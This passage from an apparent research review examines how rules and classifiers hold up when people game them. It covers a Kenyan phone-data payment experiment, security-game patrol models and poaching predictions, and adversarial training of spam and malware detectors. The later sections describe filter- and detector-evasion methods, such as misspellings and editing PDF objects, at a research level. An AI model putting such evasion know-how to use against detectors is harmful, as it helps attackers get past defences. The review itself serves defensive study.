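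The estimated costs imply that a typical participant could gain only about five cents a week by gaming the standard income rule. Yet the response model predicted that disclosing the rule would raise its typical error by 13 cents, from $3.57 to $3.70. Most of the predicted increase must therefore come from a few people who are far better at gaming the rule than everyone else.

The spread of gaming ability therefore matters more than the average cost of gaming, but it is also the part of the model that depends most on judgement. The researchers estimated each participant's gaming ability and then shrank the differences by a factor φ. They initially set φ large enough for the robust rules to differ meaningfully from the standard ones, and mostly kept it there after checking the fit in the first weeks of the test. Without these individual differences, the model was no better at predicting which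 disclosed rules would do well than a model that assumed nobody would respond.

### Errors with the formula hidden or disclosed

Participants in the hidden condition learned only the trait and the maximum reward of 1,000 shillings, about $10. Those in the disclosed condition also saw the formula in plain language and could use a calculator with sliders to see what they would earn. Besides income, the traits included intelligence (an above-median score on a non-verbal test), marital status, technical skills, number of friends and several measures of phone activity.

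The next table gives the *root mean squared error*, roughly how far a typical payment was from the right one, in dollars. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Condition | Income, standard | Income, robust | All traits, standard | All traits, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control weeks | 3.57 (0.06) | 3.58 (0.05) | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.74 (0.02) |
| Predicted if disclosed | 3.70 (0.06) | 3.59 (0.06) | 7.78 (0.21) | 4.02 (0.02) |
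| Actual, hidden | 3.55 (0.25) | 3.53 (0.22) | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| Actual, disclosed | 3.68 (0.18) | 3.48 (0.20) | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |

Across all traits, the robust rules did 51 cents better than the standard ones when participants could see the formula (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), since there were fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule. In control weeks, the robust rules did 8 cents worse because they guarded against gaming that didn't happen.

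Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When robust rules were disclosed instead, their error was 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rules (standard error 4.2 points) and about 11% higher than their own error when hidden.

An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the increase for robust rules at about 8%. EconPapers lists the final paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), in the *American Economic Review*'s ninth issue of 2026. The paper's online appendix gives the same errors as the 2025 version.

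Participants who saw the formula generally tried to exploit it. When the formula was disclosed, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that raised their payment, compared with 39% when it was hidden, though most individual estimates were not statistically significant. Hiding the formula therefore protected the standard rules partly because people guessed wrong. For example, participants who wanted to look like high earners but didn't know the formula sent more texts on average, which lowered their payment.

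The robust rule's advantage would probably be smaller for a randomly chosen trait, because the researchers favoured traits for which the robust and standard rules differed enough. This criterion was not in their original plan.

Some participants had already practised, because earlier challenges had paid them for behaviours that later appeared in a rule. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison without these participants and found a similar gap between the disclosed rules, with an error of $4.68 for the standard rules and $4.11 for the robust ones. But the standard rules had an error of $5.12 when hidden, with a standard error of 45 cents, so disclosure no longer seemed to do any harm. The evidence that robust rules do better once people know the formula is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 23% estimate of the harm from disclosure.

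### Compared with a flat payment

The comparison leaves out a rule that pays everyone the same amount, which nobody can game. For intelligence, the right payment was either $10 or nothing, so paying everyone $5 would always be wrong by exactly $5. The simulated errors for intelligence were between $4.97 and $5.00 under every rule, whether or not people changed their behaviour in response. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in either income or intelligence, so even a perfect defence against gaming would preserve little accuracy.

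Phone use may have been more informative about traits such as the number of texts a person sent in an earlier week. A rough calculation from the errors in control weeks suggests that the disclosed robust rules beat a flat payment only if phone use explained more than about a fifth of the variation in an average trait. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that anticipating responses improved the rules, but weaker evidence that the disclosed rules were worth using.

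### Too pessimistic about the standard rules

The response model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rules' error to $7.78, far above the actual figure of $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

This mistake did little damage because it concerned rules that the designer would not have chosen anyway. Exaggerating the harm from a bad rule reduces accuracy only if that rule, or another rejected for the same reason, was actually better than the chosen one. This also follows from the proof of Lin and Zrnic's bound. Björkegren and colleagues likewise conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game rather than by predicting exactly how much people will game them, and they suggest that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

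### Guessing the costs

To see how well a designer could do without an experiment, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how much Kenyan phone users would change their behaviour for money. Thirteen of the 171 were experts in fields such as development economics and machine learning, and the rest were online workers. The researchers converted the predictions into costs of changing behaviour, trained new rules with those costs, and simulated the rules' errors under the costs from the experiment.

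The guesses matched the measured costs poorly, with a correlation of 0.30. For the seven behaviours that appeared in the rules for income and intelligence, costs ranged from 3.8 to 5.9 in the survey and from 0.035 to 3.5 in the experiment. Respondents overestimated the cost of texts by a factor of about 100.

| Rule, disclosed (simulated error in dollars) | Income | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
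| Standard | 3.876 | 4.988 |
| Robust, costs from the survey | 3.644 | 4.989 |
| Standard, using only the costlier half of behaviours | 3.602 | 4.991 |
| Robust, costs from the experiment | 3.591 | 4.975 |

The rule based on guesses achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement for income, but made practically no difference for intelligence. The guesses were too high, which pushes the rule towards the standard one, so it was unlikely to do much worse than no defence. An equally large error in the other direction could have made the rule discard useful features, as in the example with calls and texts.

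Leaving out the behaviours that are easiest to change did even better for income, achieving 96% of the possible improvement. A designer still has to know which behaviours those are, but not exactly how hard each one is to change. For intelligence, leaving them out lost useful information, and the resulting rule did slightly worse than the standard one.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining of the standard rule. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, its accuracy eventually fell below its level before any retraining.

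All of these simulations assume the costs from the experiment are correct. Because the cost model overestimated how much people would game the standard rules, it probably overestimates the benefit of the alternatives too. Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2020 that their method could also outperform others on artificial data when some of the costs were wrong.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorem says that misjudging how hard it is for people to change their behaviour can be ruinous, but it depends on a cutoff score and on many people having nearly the same score. The tolerance for such errors in Kenya therefore doesn't contradict it. There, a few more calls or texts changed a payment by a few cents. A lender who approves everyone above a certain score is closer to the theorem's setting than the app was.

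### New people and longer periods

The people who faced the rules came from the same pool in which the researchers had measured the costs at most a few months earlier. The test therefore shows that, within one pool and over a few months, responses to payments for single behaviours can help predict responses to a whole formula. A lender who moves into another country, or whose customers start using a different messaging app, would have to assume that the old costs still apply. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that designers may be able to derive some costs from market prices and update them when, for example, the price of a call changes.

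Each challenge also lasted less than a week, so people had little reason to study a formula that would soon change. Real borrowers can learn for years and share what they find. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a con artist who studied an African lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A cost matrix estimated from ordinary participants would not have predicted his behaviour.

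Many field studies show that people game rules. In an Indonesian study described by Björkegren and colleagues, adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. Tests of rules that anticipate such behaviour are much rarer. As of October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other work that had estimated such a rule, put it into use and evaluated it while real people tried to manipulate it.

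## Do models of how attackers choose targets improve real patrols?

The Kenyan experiment compared rules based on one response model with rules based on none. Researchers who plan security patrols have compared several response models, mostly in online games with paid participants as attackers. Allowing for attackers' mistakes usually led to better patrols than assuming perfect rationality. But when the model of those mistakes was poor, or the data covered too few situations, defences that didn't use such a model often did better. Researchers have also tested predictions of poaching in national parks, where rangers found poaching in a larger share of the places where a model predicted it than elsewhere. This doesn't show that patrols planned with the model prevent more poaching.

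### Stackelberg security games

In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender has too few guards to cover all her targets, so she assigns them at random, with probabilities she chooses in advance. An attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then picks one target without knowing where the guards are that day. The players move in the same order as Jury and Contestant. Software based on this game has helped plan patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and assign US air marshals.

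Suppose a museum has one guard, a till and a painting that is hard to sell. If a thief robs the till, he gains 6 and the museum loses 2. If he takes the painting, he gains 2 and the museum loses 10. If he runs into the guard, neither side gains or loses anything.

If the thief is perfectly rational, the guard should watch the till as much as possible without making the painting the thief's better target. The thief is indifferent when the guard spends 75% of the time at the till, so the museum chooses 74%. The thief then expects to gain 6 × 0.26 = 1.56 from the till and 2 × 0.74 = 1.48 from the painting, so he goes for the till and the museum loses 0.52 on average. If he misjudges this small difference and goes for the painting, he expects to gain only 0.08 less, but the museum's expected loss rises to 7.40.

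### Attackers who make mistakes

In the *quantal response* model, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The attacker picks target i with probability

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ), where Uᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the probability that a guard covers the target, Rᵢ is the attacker's reward if no guard is there, and Pᵢ is his (negative) payoff if one is. When λ is 0, he chooses at random, and as λ grows, his choice approaches the best response. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) used a λ of 0.76, fitted to earlier experiments. At this value, he is about twice as likely to pick a target worth one point more.

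The table gives the museum's average loss for three ways of placing the guard. *Maximin* uses no model of the attacker and minimises the loss from whichever target is worst for the museum.

| Guard's time at the till | Perfectly rational thief | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74% (best if the thief is rational) | 0.52 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| 35% (best for λ = 0.76) | 1.30 | 1.48 | 2.40 |
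| 17% (Maximin) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The defence built for a rational thief loses more than twice as much as Maximin if the thief makes mistakes. The defence built for quantal response does better than Maximin if its λ is right, but worse if the thief chooses at random.

A later variant, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), replaces the expected payoff Uᵢ with a weighted sum:

qᵢ ∝ exp(w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ).

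People find it hard to multiply rewards by probabilities in their heads, and may instead add up how good and how risky a target looks. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) fitted weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty to the choices of 33 people. With these weights, ten extra percentage points of coverage cut a target's odds of being chosen over any other by 63%, and offsetting that takes 2.7 extra points of reward.

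### Contests with human attackers

Yang and colleagues tested the models in an online game based on the Los Angeles airport, with eight gates and three guards. Players saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard, then chose one gate to attack. At least 80 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played each version. They earned 50 cents plus a bonus of one cent per point, which averaged $1.45. The defence based on quantal response did better than both Maximin and a defence based on prospect theory with textbook parameters in all seven payoff structures (sets of rewards and penalties for the gates). It did significantly better than the defence for perfectly rational attackers in six of the seven.

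Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), then challenged quantal response with MATCH, a method that limits the damage from attackers' mistakes instead of predicting them. If the attacker deviates from his best choice, the defender's expected loss may rise by at most β times what the attacker gives up. With β = 1, the museum's guard would spend 40% of the time at the till. A thief who mistakenly went for the painting would then give up 2.8 in expected gains, and the museum's expected loss would also rise by 2.8.

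In 100 new payoff structures, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and significantly worse in 6. A statistical test rejected quantal response's predictions of people's choices, made with λ = 0.75, in 83 of the 100. Pita and colleagues refitted λ separately for 15 structures in which MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value from one setting was a poor estimate for another. MATCH still won 8 of the 15 and lost none. Because all 15 were earlier wins for MATCH, this result is weak evidence of how refitting would affect the other structures.

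Nguyen and colleagues returned to behaviour models with SUQR, whose predictions passed the same kind of test in 51% of payoff structures, compared with 8% for quantal response. They also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts chose more rationally than the online workers (fitted λ of 0.91 versus 0.77), but were still far from perfectly rational.

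The table counts the payoff structures in which one defence did significantly better than the other.

| Study | Defences compared (first against second) | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Quantal response, perfect rationality | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Pita and colleagues | Quantal response, MATCH | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SUQR, MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
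| Same, with experts | SUQR, MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Same, with experts | SUQR, perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Same, with 24 targets | SUQR with the old weights, MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Same, with 24 targets | SUQR with refitted weights, MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

MATCH also does better when it measures the attacker's losses with SUQR's weighted sum. With this change and a tuned β, it lost to SUQR in only 5 of the 22 structures and won in 3. Much of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to come from a better description of what attracts people, and a robust method can use that description too.

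We can't infer from these counts how often a method would win in practice, because Pita's and Nguyen's teams both chose payoff structures partly by how much the competing defences differed. The players also saw the exact probabilities, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

### Learning from earlier attacks

Poachers return repeatedly, so rangers can update their model as they go. Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), tested this with an online game where people placed snares in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. Each defence was tested on a different group, which played five rounds over about two weeks. On average, 38 people per group completed all five rounds, and participants earned $7.60. The first round always used Maximin, and the researchers then refitted each behaviour model to the choices made so far.

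In the second round, SUQR and two of its extensions all did significantly worse than Maximin. In one layout of the park, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with SUQR and −0.18 with Maximin. In another, SUQR's cumulative payoff overtook Maximin's only after all five rounds, and neither extension caught up in either layout. One of the extensions was itself a robust method that planned for the worst of the models fitted so far. All three included a correction for how people perceive probabilities, because without it the fitted weight on coverage was positive, which would mean that heavier patrolling attracted poachers.

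Kar and colleagues attribute the losses to the kind of data rather than the amount. Everyone saw the same patrol plan in the first round, so the data revealed little about how they would respond to other plans. Maximin also puts more rangers where there are more animals, which makes it hard to separate the attraction of the animals from the deterrent effect of the rangers.

Their own model, SHARP, avoided the early losses and did better than the other behaviour models throughout. It accounts for people's tendency to repeat what worked. After a success, 75% of players attacked a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. SHARP also gives this evidence a quarter of its full weight after the first round and more later. In the layout where SUQR did badly, SHARP had only a small advantage over Maximin in the second round (−0.10 against −0.18).

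### How much data a defender needs

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, treat learning about an attacker as ERM. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target he attacked. For T targets, a version of SUQR with a separate attractiveness for each target comes within α of the lowest possible loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of observed attacks is of the order of

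(1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + T log(T/α)).

The guarantee for a more flexible model, which assumes only that behaviour changes gradually with coverage, has T^(T+1)/α^T in place of T log(T/α). With eight targets and α = 0.1, that term is about 10¹⁶ instead of 35. But these guarantees are for the worst case, and the flexible model predicted better than SUQR on poaching records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda.

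Accurate predictions of past attacks don't guarantee a good patrol plan. Sinha and colleagues can bound the defender's loss only if the data include enough plans close to the best plan and to the one she chooses. The bound grows with the cube root of the prediction error, including any error from using the wrong type of model, so halving the bound requires cutting the error to an eighth.

The reason for needing varied plans is visible in the SUQR formula. If cᵢ is the attractiveness of target i apart from its guards, then

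ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) = w₁(xᵢ − xⱼ) + cᵢ − cⱼ.

When all the data come from a single patrol plan, a frequently attacked target may be attractive or just badly guarded. Many combinations of w₁ and c then fit the attacks equally well but give different predictions once the guards move. Attacks recorded under a second plan that changes the difference in coverage make it possible to tell these combinations apart. Sinha and colleagues analyse a defender who has to use whatever data exist. In 2016, Haghtalab and others derived similar guarantees for a defender who has some control over the plans in the data.

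### Better predictions can lead to worse patrols

Even with suitable data, the most accurate model may not lead to the best patrol. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and three targets that matter equally to the defender. A rational attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The guard's best plan is to spend half the time at each of the first two and never guard the third, so an attack succeeds 50% of the time.

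A defender who estimates the values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0 chooses this plan, although all three estimates are wrong. If she instead estimates 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, her errors are a fifth as large, but she moves some protection to the third target. The attacker then goes for one of the other two and succeeds 56% of the time.

The usual method is to fit a model of the attacker first and then use it to plan the patrol. Perrault and colleagues instead train the model to produce the best possible patrol, which is called *decision-focused learning*. During training, the algorithm computes the best patrol under the current model, estimates how well that patrol would do, and adjusts the model to improve the result. On the choices that Nguyen and colleagues had collected, decision-focused learning made predictions 2–20% worse by a standard measure but produced better patrols in most tests. The model's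 errors were larger for targets that hardly affected the defender's result and smaller for those that mattered. In simulations with plenty of data, the usual method produced patrols that were about as good.

However, Perrault and colleagues calculated how people would have responded to these new patrols instead of testing the patrols on people. They estimated each target's attractiveness from the recorded choices and used SUQR to predict the responses. The comparison therefore shows the method's benefit if SUQR is right about how people react to guards.

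### Field tests against poachers

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested a system called PAWS in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They divided each park into cells of one square kilometre. For each cell and period, a classifier predicted whether rangers would find signs of poaching, such as snares or cartridges. Its inputs included rivers, roads, villages, animal density and the amount of patrolling in the previous period, which might have deterred poachers.

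Finding nothing in a cell is weak evidence if rangers barely visited it. Xu and colleagues therefore trained several classifiers and combined their predictions. Each classifier left out negative cases below a set level of patrolling, and that level differed between classifiers. They then chose rarely patrolled blocks with high, medium and low predicted risk and asked rangers to visit them without telling them the predictions.

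| Test | Predicted risk | Cells with signs of poaching | Distance patrolled (km) | Cells with signs per 100 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 6 of 18 (33%) | 72 | 8.4 |
| | Medium | 5 of 21 (24%) | 32 | 15.7 |
| | Low | 2 of 10 (20%) | 13 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 17 of 36 (47%) | 197 | 8.6 |
| | Medium | 7 of 34 (21%) | 83 | 8.4 |
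| | Low | 1 of 13 (8%) | 45 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 14 of 42 (33%) | 104 | 13.5 |
| | Medium | 5 of 40 (13%) | 111 | 4.5 |
| | Low | 0 of 36 (0%) | 84 | 0 |

In a second test in Srepok, rangers found signs in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and none of the low-risk cells. The differences were statistically significant in both Srepok tests and in the Ugandan data as a whole.

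The Ugandan evidence is weaker because rangers walked further in high-risk cells, about 4 km per cell in the first test compared with 1.3 km in low-risk ones. Per kilometre, they found signs least often in the high-risk cells. Dividing by distance overcorrects, because a cell counts only once however many snares it contains, but effort alone could still explain the ranking in that test. In Srepok, effort was similar across the groups and the pattern was clearer, but the cells came from only five blocks per group. Neighbouring cells are likely to resemble each other, so the results are probably less certain than the significance tests suggest.

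Patrolling more evenly would not solve the problem of undetected snares. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) notes that records cover only a small portion of poaching, because rangers miss hidden snares and can't patrol everywhere. PAWS learned from what rangers had found, and Xu and colleagues tested it against what rangers found next. If snares are easier to spot in open grassland than in dense forest, the system could rank grassland as riskier and appear to be right even if both have the same number of snares.

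The tests also weren't randomised comparisons of patrol methods. Rangers didn't reach all the selected blocks in Uganda, and in Srepok the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads, influenced which blocks were selected. In the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. But no other group patrolled in the usual way that month, and the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Rangers might also have found many snares without any predictions if they had simply been sent to neglected areas. Researchers could measure the benefit of PAWS by randomly assigning comparable areas or months to either PAWS patrols or the usual ones, and then surveying all of them equally thoroughly.

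Xu and colleagues also report that accounting for uncertainty in the predictions increases snare detection by an average of 30%. They calculated that figure by comparing two patrol plans using an objective that penalises uncertain predictions, which favours the plan designed to avoid them. The field tests evaluated the risk predictions but not these plans, and didn't examine where poachers would go once patrols changed.

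Some newer work uses GUARD, a benchmark that builds security games from records of where animals live. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses GUARD's model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, with 23 possible poaching sites and elephant movements from real data. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) also uses a wildlife game built from GUARD. The animal data are real but the poachers are simulated, so these games can't show whether a response model fits actual poachers.

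## Does training on simulated evasion protect spam and malware detectors from real attackers?

Simulated spammers and malware authors, unlike simulated poachers, can do things that are impossible in reality, because designers usually simulate evasion by changing the numbers that describe a message or file instead of the message or file itself. Training on such attacks has made some detectors fully resistant to realistic attacks but has done almost nothing for others. Spam filters trained against a modelled sender did better than ordinary filters on later email, but its senders weren't reacting to those filters.

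### Changing features and changing files

A malware detector classifies a file using a list of features extracted from it, such as its size or whether it contains a certain kind of object. In a *feature-space attack*, a simulated attacker edits this list directly, usually with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In a *realisable attack*, the attacker edits the file itself, which must still do its harm, and the features change as a result.

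Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* how simulated attacks can differ from real ones. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file bigger, so a simulated attack that adds an object while reducing the file size may describe a file that nobody could make. The distance between the original and altered features is also a poor measure of how hard a change is for the attacker. Inserting instructions that do nothing can change the features a lot without affecting the malware, whereas removing a single tag can disable it.

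Training on impossible attacks can lead to over-defence, and leaving out possible ones leads to under-defence. Designers still use feature-space attacks, which change a file's extracted features rather than the file itself, because they are fast and adversarial training can need many thousands of examples. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on a Windows malware detector. A feature-space attack took 0.002 seconds per example, while one that altered real files and checked that they still worked took 45 seconds.

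### Spam filters trained against a modelled sender

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a game in which the filter's designer moves first and the sender replies, as Jury and Contestant do. In a companion paper, *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2011), Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer have both sides move at once and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

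The filter gives an email with features x the spam score w·x and blocks it if the score is positive. In the main version of both games, the sender replaces each xᵢ with the x′ᵢ that minimises

log(1 + exp(w·x′ᵢ)) + (ρ/2)·‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The first term is small when the email has a low spam score, and the second is a penalty for rewriting the email. A small ρ makes this penalty small. The same formula applies to legitimate senders, who also want their emails to arrive, but they change almost nothing because their scores are already low.

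Both papers use the same four collections of email. Three span three to seven years, and the fourth spans three months in 2007. The researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part of a collection, then tested it on the later emails in 20 chronological batches. They scored each filter by its F-measure, which combines the share of spam that the filter catches with the share of blocked emails that are spam. The table shows in how many of the 80 batches one filter did significantly better than another. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are two standard ways to train a linear classifier.

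| Filter | Compared with | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous game, logistic regression | Ordinary logistic regression | 59 | 16 | 5 |
| Simultaneous game, SVM | Ordinary SVM | 65 | 13 | 2 |
| Filter moves first | Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 18 | 5 |
| Filter moves first | Same, but the sender wants the filter to make errors | 48 | 23 | 9 |
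| Filter moves first | Simultaneous game, logistic regression | 16 | 50 | 14 |

Training against a modelled sender clearly helped, and a sender with his own interests was a better model than a worst-case attacker. The order of moves made little difference.

These counts don't show how large the gains were, but Brückner and colleagues give some figures for a simulation in which the sender either did nothing or reacted exactly as modelled. On emails from a commercial provider, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 when the sender did nothing and 0.912 when he reacted. The filter trained on the simultaneous game scored about 0.925 in both cases. Compared with logistic regression, it gained 1.3 points if the sender reacted and lost 3.3 if he didn't, so it is worth using only if the chance of a reaction is above about 70%. On the other three collections, the gains were between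 0.6 and 1.8 points and the losses between 0.1 and 1.7.

The advantage on later email depended on how much time had passed. In the three-month collection, modelling the sender helped little, probably because spam had hardly changed. The advantage also shrank as the number of training emails grew from 50 to 3,200. A large mail provider has far more labelled emails than that, so it would probably gain less than these tests suggest.

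It is also unclear whether the filters did better because they anticipated spammers. The researchers trained them years after most of the spam was sent, so those spammers can only have been reacting to other filters, and some changes in the spam probably had nothing to do with filters. Brückner and Scheffer also show that a simple version of their game is equivalent to an existing method, an SVM that requires a larger safety margin for spam than for legitimate email. A larger margin could help whenever spam varies more than other email, whatever the reason.

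The designer also has to choose ρ without knowing how much senders will change their emails. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on the 2,000 oldest emails in each collection and tuning on the next 2,000. The value of ρ made almost no difference on the tuning emails, but the choice of settings mattered much more on later ones. As in the score example, old data contained little information about how people would change their behaviour.

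### How people get messages past a filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, gave each of 265 online workers a spam or phishing email and 20 attempts to edit it so that it would pass a filter while staying close to the original. After each attempt, the workers learned whether the filter had blocked the message and, if not, its score. They earned $1 to $5 per task, depending on their best score. The filter used 500 words as features and was about 91% accurate on ordinary email.

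Designers of robust filters commonly assume that a spammer finds the smallest change that gets the message through. The participants were much less efficient. The filter blocked 77% of their submissions, and they made an average of 48 edits per submission. This average is close to the 54 words per spam email that the modelled sender added or deleted in the simultaneous game on the provider's emails, but only by coincidence, because Ke and colleagues counted changes from one attempt to the next and the modelled sender's total depends on ρ.

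The types of edit also differed from what is usually assumed. Character substitutions made up more than 45% of edits, and synonyms less than 3%. Some of the character substitutions were accidental, since many words differ by only a letter or two, but over 22% of the two-character substitutions produced a string that isn't in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling.

If a filter's features are whole words, a misspelled word no longer counts as that feature. The simulation treats this as if the sender had deleted the word, but a real reader can still understand it. The designer therefore overestimates how much a sender loses by removing words.

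Ke and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving half of the tasks a scoring rule that didn't penalise synonyms and small misspellings. Average scores, on a scale from 10 to 100, were 30 under this rule and 24 under the standard one. The difference almost vanished in a version of the experiment where the filter reversed 10% of its decisions at random.

The random reversals made learning much harder. If behaviour had not changed, they would have reduced the share of messages blocked from 77% to about 72%, because they would have let through more messages than they newly blocked. Instead, the share rose to 82%. But randomly reversing a tenth of a filter's decisions would cut its accuracy from 91% to about 83%, which few mail users would accept.

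Evasion was also harder when the filter used more of the words in the original message. This is a reason to be careful about dropping features that add little accuracy on past data, a common practice in machine learning.

Ke and colleagues used these data to build a model that predicts which words a person trying to evade a filter will change next. In simulation, it scored 29.9 for the ordinary filter and 20.8 for the random one, close to the participants' averages of 26.9 and 20.3. They suggest using the model to train filters but didn't do so. The participants weren't spammers and had only 20 attempts, and nobody checked whether their messages would still have fooled a recipient.

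### PDF malware and conserved features

For malware, researchers can test a defence against attacks on real files. Tong and colleagues did this with four detectors of malicious PDFs. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, use the file's structure, meaning which kinds of object it contains and how they are linked. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content such as keywords and information about the file's author. One version uses numerical features, and the other records only whether each feature is present.

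In the main test, the realisable attack could insert, delete or swap objects in a PDF. It counted as successful only if the file was still harmful when tested on an isolated computer. Tong and colleagues defended each detector with adversarial training, using either feature-space attacks or the realisable attack. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which the realisable attack failed.

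| Detector | Ordinary training | Feature-space attacks | Feature-space attacks, conserved features fixed | The realisable attack itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 (structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost (structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical (content) | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no (content) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Training on feature-space attacks left the structure-based detectors vulnerable to roughly a third of the attacks, but it fully protected the numerical version of PDFRate. The yes-or-no version uses the same 135 features but didn't need protection from this attack. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the training method.

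Tong and colleagues improved the simulation by holding *conserved features* fixed. These are features that an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malware. For example, a file that runs a harmful script needs an object that contains the script. The simulated attacker can therefore no longer evade detection by deleting something that a real attacker needs. SL2013 has only 8 conserved features out of 6,087, and Hidost has 7 out of 961.

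Ordinary statistics are a poor way to find conserved features. Tong and colleagues used a standard method to pick the 8 features that best separated malicious from harmless files, and only 3 of them were conserved. A feature can identify past malware well just because attackers were careless. Many left the author's name blank, for example, but could easily fill it in. The researchers instead used an automated procedure to find features that affect whether the malware still works. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript, which an expert would probably choose, raised SL2013's resistance to 100% but Hidost's only to 53%.

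Training on unrestricted feature-space attacks made it harder to catch unaltered malware without raising many false alarms. Keeping the conserved features fixed in the simulated attacks also removed most of this over-defence. An SL2013 detector trained on only the 8 conserved features withstood every attack in the main test, but it was too inaccurate on ordinary files to be a good alternative.

Detectors trained on the realisable attack often failed when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks, so the last column of the table doesn't show that designers should always train on realisable attacks. Against an attack that only adds features, most of these detectors caught nothing, while the detectors whose training kept conserved features fixed caught everything. This attack altered only the features, but adding the corresponding objects to a PDF would be possible, at least for the structure-based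 detectors. Another attack exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software extracts features. It evaded a detector based only on conserved features every time, but succeeded only 2% of the time against the one trained on feature-space attacks with those features fixed.

So a realistic attack can be too narrow a model of how attackers respond, because training on it prepares the detector for one attacker's methods. A feature-space attack covers many more changes, and a few restrictions can remove enough of the impossible ones. This worked well for PDFs, where the researchers could identify what malware needs to function.

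### When unrealistic attacks are good enough

Dyrmishi and colleagues made a similar comparison for text, network traffic and Windows programs. For each task, they trained one classifier on unrealistic attacks and another on realistic ones, then measured the accuracy of each on examples altered by the realistic attack. The unrealistic attack on text replaced characters, and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), the realistic attack followed rules such as total bytes equalling the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The unrealistic attack ignored these rules, and none of its examples could have been real traffic.

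| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic attacks | Realistic attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| News topics | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

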